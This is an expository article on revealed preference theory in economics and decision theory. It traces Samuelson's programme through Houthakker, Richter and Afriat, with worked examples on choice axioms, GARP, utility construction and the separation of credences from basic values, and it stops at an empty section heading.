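# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Its Choices

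## What are choices, preferences, credences and basic values?

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics and decision theory that infers what an agent prefers from what the agent chooses. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938 as a theory of what an economist can say about a shopper from a record of prices and purchases alone. Economists now use its methods to estimate how agents rank options from observed choices and to predict unobserved ones. When an agent does not know how an option will turn out, the agent's choice depends on both how likely the agent thinks each result is and how much the agent values it. A ranking of options combines the two, and much of the theory's difficulty lies in separating them.

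### Options, menus and rankings

Suppose a customer visits a café that sells tea, coffee and hot milk. An *option* is something she can choose, under a stated description. A *menu* is the set of options available on one occasion, which may not match the café's printed menu. If the coffee machine is broken, her menu is tea and milk. A *choice function* is a rule that gives the option or options she would choose from each menu. For example, she might choose tea whenever it is available, and coffee when the only options are coffee and milk. The function covers menus she will never face, so a record of her actual orders shows only part of it.

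A *preference* is one agent's ranking of options. This customer's choices fit the ranking tea, then coffee, then milk. Decision theorists say that this ranking *rationalises* her choices, meaning that she takes the highest-ranked option on every menu. They usually build such a ranking from the relation "at least as good as". She strictly prefers tea to coffee if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee but not the reverse, and she is indifferent if she ranks each at least as high as the other.

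They then require the ranking to meet two conditions. *Completeness* requires that she can compare any two options, either ranking one above the other or ranking them equally. *Transitivity* requires, for example, that if she ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as milk, she ranks tea at least as high as milk.

Philosophers dispute both of these conditions, though they look harmless for three drinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Whether this counts against completeness depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences merely represent choices, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. If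 a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may not have made one.

The café customer's preferences can violate transitivity. Suppose she is offered 1,000 cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the one before. She cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

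The best-known defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea, and will pay 10 cents for any swap to a drink she prefers. She starts with tea, pays to swap it for milk, pays to swap the milk for coffee, and pays to swap the coffee for tea. She now has the drink she began with and is 30 cents poorer. The argument assumes that she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, but someone who saw the pattern might stop.

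### What kind of number is a utility?

A *utility function* represents a ranking of options by assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked options. A ranking of finitely many options can be represented this way exactly when it is complete and transitive. This result means only that one can number the items in an ordered list.

How much utilities mean depends on their scale. On an *ordinal* scale, only their order is meaningful. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, but 100, 0 and −8 fit them just as well.

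On an *interval* scale, the sizes of the gaps are meaningful too, but the zero and the unit are conventional, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. 10°C is 50°F and 20°C is 68°F, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales. But if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. Length is measured on a stronger scale, a *ratio* scale, where only the unit is conventional, so "four times as long" is true in both inches and centimetres. Theorists call both interval and ratio scales *cardinal*.

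The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s treated utility as a quantity. On the usual account, described in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007), it was a quantity of pleasure, so one basket of goods might yield 20 units and another 25. Francis Edgeworth, a leading member of the school, hoped in 1881 for a "hedonimeter" that would measure it.

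No instrument for measuring pleasure appeared, and by the early twentieth century the doubts had grown stronger. The evidence for amounts of pleasure came from introspection, which earlier thinkers had accepted as a form of observation. John Stuart Mill, a firm empiricist, defended its use in economics. On Hands's reading, the change came less from a sudden respect for evidence than from a narrower idea of evidence that excluded introspection. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that since nobody could accurately measure pleasure, social scientists should confine themselves to comparisons of better and worse. The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky wanted to free economics of psychological assumptions altogether.

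Another complaint was that utility explained nothing. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) recalled economists who insisted that people maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they could reply only that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson said, admitting that he was exaggerating a little, that removing the redundant word leaves only the statement that "people do what they do".

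Economists could stop treating utility as a quantity because demand theory did not need it to be one. A shopper with a fixed budget buys the basket she ranks highest among those she can afford, so changing the utility numbers without changing their order does not change what she buys. In 1934 the British economists John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt demand theory on this ordinal basis.

Jevons, Menger and Walras never held that utility is measurable on an interval scale. Moscati (2013), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras really cardinalists?*, argues that they took measuring to mean finding a unit and counting how many times it goes into the object, as with a ruler. According to *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, the interval-scale notion entered economics only later, out of a discussion that Pareto had started. The psychologist S. S. Stevens coined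 "ordinal" and "interval" as names for scales in the early 1940s, as Velleman and Wilkinson note in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Even a good argument that utility, unlike length, has no natural unit leaves open whether it can be measured on an interval scale, as temperature is.

### Samuelson's aim, and how it changed

Samuelson thought the ordinal reformers had not gone far enough. Their theory still relied on indifference curves, lines joining baskets that a buyer finds equally good, and it assumed that these curves have a certain shape. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Samuelson applied the reformers' own criticism to this assumption. If an economist cannot learn by introspection how utility behaves, he cannot learn that way how indifference curves slope either. And if he believes in the shape only because it leads to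 plausible market behaviour, his argument is circular. Samuelson wrote that modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", which he proposed to remove.

Ordinal utility theory restricts a buyer's demand function, the rule that gives the quantity she buys of each good at each set of prices and each income. Samuelson wanted to derive those restrictions from a consistency condition on observable choices, which economists now call the weak axiom, without mentioning utility or preference. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that this gave him some of the restrictions but not all. The missing one concerns how the price of one good affects demand for another. Suppose the price of tea rises slightly, and the buyer receives just enough money to leave her as well off as before. Utility theory implies that her demand for coffee then changes by the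 same amount as her demand for tea would if the price of coffee rose equally and she were compensated in the same way. The weak axiom does not guarantee this when there are more than two goods.

In 1938 Samuelson was not troubled by the missing restriction, and wrote that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem" for anyone willing to give up utility. His view was consistent, because the restriction is one of the conditions a buyer's demand must meet to be derived from a utility function, and a theorist who wants to give up utility has no reason to care whether it can be.

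Ten years later, Samuelson's goal had changed to finding the consumer's preferences. In *Consumption Theory in Terms of Revealed Preference* (1948), he wrote that "the individual guinea-pig, by his market behaviour, reveals his preference pattern", provided there is a consistent pattern to reveal. For the case of two goods, he showed how enough observations of prices and quantities would trace out an indifference curve, a concept he had earlier wanted to do without.

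In *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function* (1950), the Dutch economist Hendrik Houthakker strengthened Samuelson's condition enough to ensure that, for any number of goods, a utility function of the usual kind could describe the buyer's preferences. Revealed preference theory now had the same implications for demand as ordinal utility theory. It had begun as an attempt to eliminate utility, but economists could now use it to derive utility from choices.

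Samuelson presented this as the completion of his plan. According to Beck, he said in 1950 that he had always wanted a theory with all the empirical content of ordinal utility theory and a sounder basis in observation. In his Nobel lecture he added that he had guessed at the stronger condition but failed to prove that it worked, even with help from leading mathematicians. Wong, in *The Foundation of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's successive papers are consistent, and the dismissive remark of 1938 is hard to reconcile with his later account.

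### Adding uncertainty

Models of consumer choice can usually leave out the buyer's beliefs because, as Beck notes, they assume that buyers have all the relevant information about what is on offer. Without that assumption, a customer's ranking of drinks is not enough to determine what they will order.

Suppose a customer at a café can take either the last cup of coffee or a covered pot that holds tea or hot milk. Taking the pot is an *act*, an option whose outcome depends on the state of the world, in this case what the pot contains. Her *credence* that the pot holds tea is her degree of belief that it does, a number from 0 to 1. If it is 0.6, her credence that the pot holds milk is 0.4. The *basic value* of an outcome, here a drink, is how much she values it for its own sake, regardless of how likely it is.

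Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, she should choose the act with the highest *expected utility*. This is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. If tea has utility 1, coffee 0.75 and milk 0, the pot has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The coffee is certain, so its expected utility is 0.75 and she should take it.

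This calculation needs more than an ordinal scale. Every row below ranks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, and her credences are the same throughout:

| Tea | Coffee | Milk | Expected utility of the pot | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.2 | Pot |
| 100 | 0 | −8 | 56.8 | Pot |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | Coffee |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | Coffee |

If only the order of the numbers mattered, the advice would depend on which numbers a theorist chose. The last two rows agree because they use the same interval scale in different units. In both, the gap between tea and coffee is a third of the gap between coffee and milk. Changing the zero point or the unit preserves that proportion, so it also preserves the ranking of acts.

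So expected utility requires the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, which the ordinalists thought could not be inferred from choices. But they were thinking of choices between certain outcomes. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already described how choices under uncertainty can determine the relative sizes of the gaps, provided that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann rediscovered the idea, and in 1944 he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version.

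If the customer's credence in tea rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and her utilities stay as they are in the third row, the pot's expected utility rises to 0.8, above the coffee's 0.75. Her preference between the two acts reverses, although she likes each drink as much as before. "She prefers the pot" is therefore a claim about how she ranks acts, while "she prefers tea" is a claim about how she ranks outcomes.

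### Three claims under one name

Writers use "revealed preference theory" for several things, and some of the quarrels about it come from running them together. Beck separates three.

"Revealed preference" can refer to the research programme that runs from Samuelson and Houthakker to present-day methods for fitting utility functions to data. This programme itself includes sharply different theories, as Hands (2014) argues in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*. It raises the mathematical question of which patterns of choice a ranking or a utility function can rationalise, and how much the choices determine about that ranking or function.

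Another view is that economists should use only people's choices as evidence, and set aside what they say in interviews or what a brain scanner records. The question here is whether an observer can infer an agent's preferences from choices alone, when different beliefs may lead to the same choice.

The last, behaviourism about preference, is a claim about what preferences are. On this view, to say that someone prefers tea to coffee is only to say that she would choose tea in certain circumstances where coffee is available. The claim is about how economists use the word in their work, so an economist can accept it and still mean something about her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. Mentalists about preference disagree. They think that economists too are talking about states of mind that help to cause choices, and so that a preference can explain a choice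 rather than only describe it.

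## How does a set of choices yield a preference ordering?

Some patterns of choices fit no ranking, such as choosing tea over coffee, coffee over milk and milk over tea. Revealed preference theorists therefore want to know when a ranking exists, as well as how to find it. For choices from menus, the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave an answer in 1959 and the Indian economist Amartya Sen completed it in 1971. They assumed that an observer knows what the agent would choose from a great many menus. A record of someone's shopping contains much less information, and deriving a utility function from it required a different condition and a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat.

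### Conditions on choices from menus

Suppose an observer knows the café customer's choice function, which gives the drinks she would be content to take from each menu. She "chooses" every drink the function gives, so she may choose more than one from the same menu. She chooses x *over* y if both are on the menu and she chooses x but not y.

An agent's choices satisfy the *weak axiom of revealed preference* if, whenever she chooses x from a menu that contains y, she never chooses y from a menu that contains x. She violates the axiom if she picks tea over coffee one day and coffee over tea on another.

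Sen worked with two simpler conditions, alpha and beta. Under *alpha*, if she chooses x from a menu, she still chooses x when other options are removed. For example, if she picks tea from the full board, she still picks it when the coffee machine breaks. Under *beta*, if she chooses both x and y from a menu, she chooses either both or neither when options are added.

When the observer knows her choice from every pair, the weak axiom holds exactly when alpha and beta both hold. The weak axiom implies alpha. Suppose she chooses x from a large menu, and let y be anything she chooses from a smaller menu that contains x and only items from the large one. She chose x when y was available, so she cannot choose y and reject x, and must choose x from the smaller menu too. The weak axiom also implies beta. Suppose she chooses both x and y from a small menu, and x from a larger menu that includes everything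 in the small one. She chose y when x was available, so she cannot choose x and reject y, and must choose y from the larger menu too.

Now assume alpha and beta instead. Suppose she chooses x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options. By alpha, she chooses both x and y from the pair {x, y}. Since she chooses y from the second menu, by beta she chooses x from it too. So she has not chosen y over x, and the weak axiom holds.

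Alpha and beta can fail separately, with different results. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) describes a shopper who, when offered two fruits at a time, chooses apples over bananas, kiwis and dates. She would take either bananas or kiwis when offered those two, and she chooses each of them over dates. These choices form a ranking with apples at the top and dates at the bottom. But when offered all four fruits, she would take either apples or dates. Alpha fails because she would not take dates when offered only apples and dates. The ranking from her pairwise choices therefore does not explain her choice from all four.

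Schenone also describes a traveller who chooses Amsterdam over Brussels, but would accept either option when choosing between Korea and one of those cities. She would accept Amsterdam or Korea if offered all three. Beta fails here because she accepts both Brussels and Korea when offered that pair, but accepts Korea and not Brussels from the larger menu. Her choices still make some sense, since she rejects Brussels only when she could have Amsterdam. But they violate transitivity, because ranking Brussels equal to Korea and Korea equal to Amsterdam would require her to rank Brussels equal to Amsterdam, and she does not.

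Perhaps she cannot compare Korea with the two cities, rather than finding it equal to them. Her choice function would be the same in either case. Suzumura (2006), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, distinguishes two senses in which an option can be the best on a menu: it is at least as good as every other option, or no other option is better. The two senses coincide if the agent can compare every pair of options. If she cannot, she may accept either of two options without being able to rank them.

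Schenone splits the weak axiom into two axioms in another way. One holds exactly when choices between pairs form a ranking, as the fruit shopper's do. The other holds exactly when choices between pairs account for choices from larger menus, as the traveller's do. If someone breaks the weak axiom, an observer can then tell whether the person has no ranking or has one but does not follow it.

### Why the weak axiom is enough

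Suppose the customer always chooses something, and the observer knows what she would choose from every menu of two or three options. Then her choices satisfy the weak axiom exactly when a complete and transitive ranking rationalises them, meaning that she chooses all of the highest-ranked options on each menu and no others. Arrow had suggested working with choices from every finite menu, but Sen noted, as Suzumura points out, that the theory needs only the menus of two and three.

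An agent who always chooses the highest-ranked options on a menu satisfies the weak axiom. If she chooses x from a menu containing y, then x ranks at least as high as y. If she chose y but not x from another menu containing both, y would have to rank above x, contradicting the first choice.

The observer builds the ranking from the agent's choices between pairs of options, placing x at least as high as y if she chooses x from {x, y}. The proof that this works has three steps, the second of which follows an argument in Wakker's *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference* (1989).

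1. The ranking is complete. She chooses at least one option from every pair, so x ranks at least as high as y, or y at least as high as x, or both.
2. The ranking is transitive. Suppose she chooses x from {x, y} and y from {y, z}. Now offer her {x, y, z}. If she chooses z, she must choose y too, because she chose y when z was available and so cannot choose z over y. If she chooses y, she must choose x too, for the same reason. So x is among her choices from the three whatever else she takes. That means she has chosen x when z was available. She cannot then choose z over x from {x, z}, so she chooses x from that pair.
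3. The ranking rationalises her choice from every menu. If she chooses x from a menu containing y, she cannot choose y over x from {x, y}, so x ranks at least as high as y, and likewise for everything else on the menu. Conversely, suppose x ranks at least as high as everything on a menu, and let w be something she chooses from it. She chose x from {x, w}, so she cannot choose w over x from the full menu, and must choose x as well.

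The observer derives the ranking entirely from the pairs and needs the triples only in the second step, to rule out cycles. With ten drinks there are 1,013 menus of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. An observer who finds no violation among those 165 has a ranking and can use it to predict the agent's choices from the other 848.

Suppose an agent chooses a over b, b over c, and a over c. The ranking a, b, c fits these choices, and if she follows it, she will choose a from {a, b, c}.

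If the last of these choices is instead c over a, whatever she picks from {a, b, c} breaks alpha. If she picks a, alpha requires her to choose a from {a, c}, but she chose c. If she picks b, she must choose b from {a, b}, but she chose a. If she picks c, she must choose c from {b, c}, but she chose b. Accepting two or all three options also breaks alpha, because she rejects each one in favor of another when only those two are available.

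Sen himself later argued that a sensible person can have good reasons to break conditions of this kind. The theorem applies only if her choices satisfy them.

### Cycles that the weak axiom misses

Suppose the observer sees her choose from each pair of options but never from all three. She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. No ranking fits these choices, but they satisfy the weak axiom. To violate it, she would have to choose x over y from one menu and y over x from another, and no two options appear together on more than one menu here.

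Someone who studies purchases doesn't see choices from every finite menu. A shopper with a budget can buy any basket she can afford, so she never faces a menu of exactly two or three baskets. Suzumura accepts that there is no convincing reason to limit the theory to budgets, but he also sees no particular reason to assume that an observer has choices from every finite menu. He therefore doesn't restrict which menus the observer has choices from.

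A shopper who spends 2 dollars a week shows how a cycle can hide in purchases. The prices are in dollars per kilo:

| Week | Tea | Coffee | Sugar | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 kilo of tea |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 kilo of coffee |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 kilo of sugar |

In week 1 she bought tea when she could have bought a kilo of coffee and had a dollar left over, so she seems to prefer tea to coffee. She could not have afforded a kilo of sugar that week. By the same reasoning, she prefers coffee to sugar in week 2 and sugar to tea in week 3. No two of these purchases contradict each other, because for any two baskets, she bought the same one whenever she could afford both. The observer finds a contradiction only by considering all three weeks together.

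The example needs three goods. With only two, any list of purchases that satisfies the weak axiom is also free of longer cycles, which *Transitivity of preferences* traces to a 1958 paper by Rose. The symmetry between the effects of different prices on demand, which Samuelson's weak axiom does not guarantee in general, also holds automatically with two goods.

In 1950, Houthakker extended the axiom from single choices to chains of them. Suppose a shopper buys basket x when she could have bought y, and another time buys y when she could have bought z. She has then indirectly revealed a preference for x over z, even if she never had to choose between those two. Under Houthakker's *strong axiom*, no such chain of different baskets may lead back to its first basket. The tea, coffee and sugar purchases form a chain that does, so they violate the axiom.

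The strong axiom also rules out ties. If a customer would accept either tea or coffee from the same menu, each is revealed at least as good as the other, which forms a cycle. The American economist Marcel Richter allowed for ties in 1966. His condition, *congruence*, lets a chain of choices lead back to its start, but requires that if a chain leads from x to y, the customer never turns down x in favour of y.

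Richter proved that congruence holds exactly when a complete and transitive ranking rationalises the choices, whichever menus are observed. The construction starts by ranking x at least as high as y whenever a chain leads from x to y. This relation is transitive, because two chains that meet form a longer chain, and congruence ensures that it respects every case in which the agent chose one option over another. It may leave some pairs unranked, so Wakker adds comparisons between options that no chain connects. Ranking x above y cannot then create a cycle, because a cycle would need a chain from y back to x, and there is none. With infinitely many options, guaranteeing that this process can be completed requires Zorn's lemma, a principle from set theory.

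If the observed choices don't determine how two options rank against each other, their order in the preference ordering is arbitrary. For example, if the observer has seen the customer choose only a over b and c over d, congruence holds, and an ordering that fits those choices could rank a above c or c above a.

### Purchases at known prices

Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist knows a consumer's whole demand function (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). No one has ever had that much data. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964; published in a journal in 1967) starts instead from a finite list of purchases, with the prices and the basket bought recorded for each.

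A shopper's menu contains every basket that cost no more than the one she bought. By buying basket x, she reveals that x is at least as good as every other basket on the menu. If basket y cost less than x, she also reveals that x is better than y, because she could have bought y with a little more of everything.

That inference depends on the assumption that there is always some slightly different basket she would like more, which economists call *local non-satiation*. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if the theory allowed a buyer to be indifferent between all baskets, it would fit any purchases.

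A list of purchases satisfies the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, if no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict preference. Suppose tea and coffee each cost a dollar a kilo, and a buyer with 6 dollars a week buys three kilos of each in the first week, then two kilos of tea and four of coffee in the second. Both baskets cost 6 dollars, so each is revealed at least as good as the other. This violates the strong axiom but not GARP, since she may be indifferent between them.

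Afriat proved that four conditions on a finite list of purchases are equivalent. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state them in roughly this way:

- Some complete, transitive and locally non-satiated ranking rationalises the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- For each purchase t there is a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t, uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (what basket s would have cost at the prices of purchase t − what she spent on purchase t).
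- A continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the purchases.

"Rationalise" has a looser sense here than in Richter's theorem. The basket she bought must be one of the best she could afford, but others may tie with it. A utility function is *concave* if the utility of a mixture of two baskets is always at least the corresponding weighted average of their utilities.

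The inequalities in the third condition can be derived by supposing that the buyer maximises a smooth, concave utility function and buys some of every good. The last cent she spends on tea then adds as much utility as the last cent she spends on coffee, since otherwise she could do better by moving a cent from one to the other. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret λₜ as this common rate, the extra utility she would get per extra dollar at the time of purchase t. A straight-line estimate of the utility of another basket s starts from uₜ and adds λₜ for each dollar by which s would have cost more than she spent, or subtracts λₜ for each dollar by which it would have cost less. Because concave functions curve downwards, the true utility of s is at most this estimate, which gives the inequality in the third condition.

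### Building a utility function from two purchases

The pair (x, y) stands for a basket with x kilos of tea and y kilos of coffee. On Monday both cost a dollar a kilo, and a shopper buys (3, 3). On Friday tea still costs a dollar a kilo but coffee costs three dollars, and she buys (4, 1).

| Prices | Cost of (3, 3) | Cost of (4, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: tea 1, coffee 1 | 6 | 5 | (3, 3) |
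| Friday: tea 1, coffee 3 | 12 | 7 | (4, 1) |

On Monday she spent 6 dollars on (3, 3) when (4, 1) would have cost 5, so she revealed a strict preference for (3, 3). On Friday she spent 7 dollars on (4, 1), but (3, 3) would have cost 12, so that purchase does not reveal a preference for (4, 1) over (3, 3). Her revealed preferences therefore contain no cycle, and her choices satisfy GARP.

Let u₁ and λ₁ belong to Monday's purchase and u₂ and λ₂ to Friday's. At Monday's prices, Friday's basket would have cost a dollar less than she spent. At Friday's prices, Monday's basket would have cost 5 dollars more. So Afriat's inequalities are

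u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 5λ₂.

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, then u₁ must exceed u₂ by at least 1 and at most 5. The simplest solution is u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.

Each purchase now gives an upper limit on the utility of any basket (x, y). Monday's limit is 1 + (x + y − 6), which is x + y − 5. Friday's is 0 + (x + 3y − 7), which is x + 3y − 7. Afriat's method takes the lower of the two:

U(x, y) = min(x + y − 5, x + 3y − 7).

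This gives (3, 3) a utility of min(1, 5) = 1, and (4, 1) a utility of min(0, 0) = 0. The function rationalises both purchases, because no basket she could afford on either day has a higher utility than the one she bought. Any basket that cost 6 dollars or less on Monday has x + y of at most 6, so its utility is at most 1, the utility of (3, 3). Any basket that cost 7 dollars or less on Friday has x + 3y of at most 7, so its utility is at most 0, the utility of (4, 1).

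According to this function, an extra kilo of coffee is worth three kilos of tea to her until she has one kilo of coffee, and one kilo of tea after that. The function also gives many baskets the same utility. On Monday, (5, 1) would have given her the same utility as (3, 3), so the function is consistent with her purchase but would not have predicted it. Later theorists showed, as Dziewulski and colleagues report, that purchases satisfy the strong axiom exactly when they fit a utility function with a single best basket for every budget. Her purchases also satisfy the strong axiom, so a function of this kind fits them.

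When GARP fails, the inequalities have no solution. Suppose that on Friday she had instead spent 12 dollars on (0, 4). She could have bought (3, 3) for the same money, so she reveals that (0, 4) is at least as good. But on Monday (0, 4) would have cost only 4 of the 6 dollars she spent on (3, 3), which reveals that she strictly prefers (3, 3). The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂. Since λ₁ is positive, the first requires u₂ to be lower than u₁, which contradicts the second.

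For longer lists, Dziewulski and colleagues give a recipe for finding the numbers. It starts with the baskets to which she has revealed no other basket strictly preferred, either directly or through a chain of purchases, and assigns each of them u = 0 and λ = 1. It then works down through the remaining baskets in tiers, giving each basket a u low enough to satisfy the limits set by the baskets above it, and then a λ large enough that the limits it sets on those baskets are not below their utilities. A large enough λ always exists because every basket in a higher tier would have cost more than she spent on this one. If a higher basket had not cost more, she would have revealed this one to be at least as good, and this one would not be in a lower tier. For Monday and Friday the recipe gives utilities of 0 and −1, which produce the same function as before, minus 1.

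A computer can check GARP or solve the inequalities quickly, and experimenters now use such checks on choices that people make in the laboratory.

These checks assume that the buyer can spend her last cent on something she wants. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer for whom this is false. Suppose goods come only in whole units. Tea costs 3 dollars and coffee 2, and she buys one tea. Later the prices are swapped, and she buys one coffee for 3 dollars. Each time she bought the more expensive drink, so each purchase reveals a strict preference that contradicts the other, and her choices violate GARP. But she may value the two drinks equally and care only about how many she gets. She could afford just one each time, and the dollar she would have saved was no use to her. If she could have spent that dollar on another good she wanted, sold in any quantity, she would have bought the cheaper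 drink each time, and her purchases would have satisfied GARP.

### The shape of indifference curves

Samuelson complained in 1938 that economists assumed a certain shape for indifference curves without evidence. By Afriat's theorem, if a finite list of purchases fits some locally non-satiated ranking, it also fits a concave utility function, whose indifference curves have the usual shape. Purchases at fixed prices therefore cannot be evidence for or against the shape, and an economist who assumes it is going beyond what the purchases show.

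Indifference curves of the usual shape represent *convex* preferences, for which a mixture of two baskets is at least as good as the worse of the two. An observer could detect a violation only if a buyer turned down a mixture for something worse than both baskets in it. But at fixed prices, a half-and-half mixture costs the average of the two baskets, so a buyer who can afford the mixture can afford at least one of them. Choosing something worse than that basket already violates GARP, so assuming convexity adds no further testable restriction.

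Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, study choices when prices depend on quantity. Suppose a shop charges a dollar for the first kilo of each good and 3 dollars for the second. A customer with 3 dollars can afford a kilo of tea and a kilo of coffee, but not two kilos of either. Because she can afford this even mix of the two larger purchases but neither purchase itself, her choices could show that her preferences are not convex even if those choices satisfy GARP. Quah and Tang give an exact test for whether they do show this. A naive test might check every set of options that she is known to prefer to something else, and the number of sets doubles with each option added. Their algorithm needs at most one check per option.

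They also identify the budgets for which GARP is still enough to guarantee that her purchases fit a convex preference, even if there are infinitely many of them. These are the budgets where mixing two baskets she cannot afford never produces one she can, as happens when a shop gives quantity discounts. Quah and Tang also prove a counterpart to Richter's theorem. Suppose that mixing two options that are not on a menu never produces one that is, and that she would choose any mixture of the options she would choose from a menu. Then congruence guarantees a convex ranking that gives exactly her choices.

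### How much of the ranking the choices determine

An observer who knows the customer's choice from every pair has the whole ranking. Any other ranking would disagree with at least one of those choices. Purchases usually leave more open. Monday's and Friday's purchases also fit the function min(x + y − 3, x + 3y − 7), which comes from setting u₁ to 3 instead of 1. The two functions disagree about baskets that she has not bought:

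| Basket | min(x + y − 5, x + 3y − 7) | min(x + y − 3, x + 3y − 7) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 1 |

The first function ranks (4, 1) above (2, 2), and the second ranks (2, 2) above (4, 1). Her choices on Monday and Friday don't show which ranking is right. On Monday she could afford both but bought something she preferred to either, and on Friday (2, 2) would have cost 8 dollars when she spent 7. If she later bought one of them when the other was cheaper, the observer could rule out one of the functions, though many others would remain.

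An observer can also narrow the possibilities by assuming more about her. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which the goods are payments that depend on the toss of a fair coin. A ticket that pays a dollar on heads costs 2 tokens, and one that pays a dollar on tails costs 1. She spends 2 tokens on a heads ticket. A single purchase cannot break GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function rationalises it. Yet the same tokens would have bought two tails tickets, which offer an equal chance of twice the money. If the observer assumes that she wants more money, cares only about the amounts and their chances, and knows that the coin is fair, then no ranking that meets these assumptions can explain her choice. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a stronger version of GARP that includes requirements of this kind.

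Each ranking the observer recovers is only ordinal, so the size of the gap between the utilities 1 and 0 has no meaning. The λs don't measure how much she gains from an extra dollar either, although they appear to. Changing u₁ and both λs from 1 to 10 multiplies the whole utility function by 10, and the new function fits her purchases just as well.

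## Why is a preference an abstraction from credences and basic values?

A shopper who buys three kilos of tea knows what she is getting, so a ranking of baskets can stand for what she values. But if an agent ranks acts by expected utility, her credences and basic values together determine the ranking. An observer cannot recover them from the ranking alone, because many combinations of credences and basic values produce the same ranking.

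### Two people with umbrellas

Ann and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Both value staying dry with nothing to carry at 10, and getting wet at 0. These two numbers only fix the scale for each person, and don't imply that Ann dislikes getting wet exactly as much as Ben does. Carrying an umbrella keeps them dry in any weather. Ann hardly minds carrying one and values that outcome at 8, while Ben finds it a nuisance and values it at 5. Ann's credence that it will rain is 0.3, and Ben's is 0.6.

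The expected utility of taking the umbrella is just the value of carrying it. The expected utility of leaving it is 10 times the credence that the day will be dry, which is 7 for Ann and 4 for Ben. Both take the umbrella. Then they hear a forecast that they both trust, and each now has a credence of 0.4 in rain:

| | Credence in rain | Take the umbrella | Leave it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
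| Ann before the forecast | 0.3 | 8 | 7 | Take |
| Ben before the forecast | 0.6 | 5 | 4 | Take |
| Ann after the forecast | 0.4 | 8 | 6 | Take |
| Ben after the forecast | 0.4 | 5 | 6 | Leave |

Someone who knew only that Ann and Ben both preferred to take an umbrella would have had no reason to expect them to choose differently from each other after the forecast, and could not have known that it would make rain seem more likely to Ann and less likely to Ben. Ann takes the umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above 0.2, and Ben only when his is above 0.5. To predict what each will do after the forecast, the observer needs their new credences and these thresholds, which depend on their basic values. If Ann and Ben had seen a dark cloud instead of hearing a forecast they trusted outright, their new credences would also have depended on their old ones.

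Someone with these values for staying dry and getting wet takes the umbrella if the value of carrying it is more than 10 × (1 − credence in rain). If her credence in rain is 0.1, she takes it when carrying it is worth 9.5 to her, and if her credence is 0.9, she takes it even when carrying it is worth only 2. Taking the umbrella rules out some combinations, such as a credence of 0.3 with a value of 5, but any credence between 0 and 1 is compatible with some value of carrying it.

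A change in someone's choices is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose Ben takes his umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday. His credence in rain may have fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. Or it may have stayed at 0.6, but he has hurt his shoulder and now values carrying an umbrella at only 3, which is less than the 4 he expects from leaving it.

Ranking more acts doesn't necessarily tell Ann and Ben apart. If they can also take a taxi, and each values paying for a dry ride at 3, then before the forecast both rank the umbrella first, going without it second and the taxi last. But if they could bet on either rain or a dry day to win a small prize, Ann would bet on a dry day and Ben on rain, provided the prize is worth as much to them in either weather. A ranking that includes enough such bets contains far more information than a ranking of ways to get to work, and Ramsey and his successors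 used them to measure credences and basic values.

### The argument from belief

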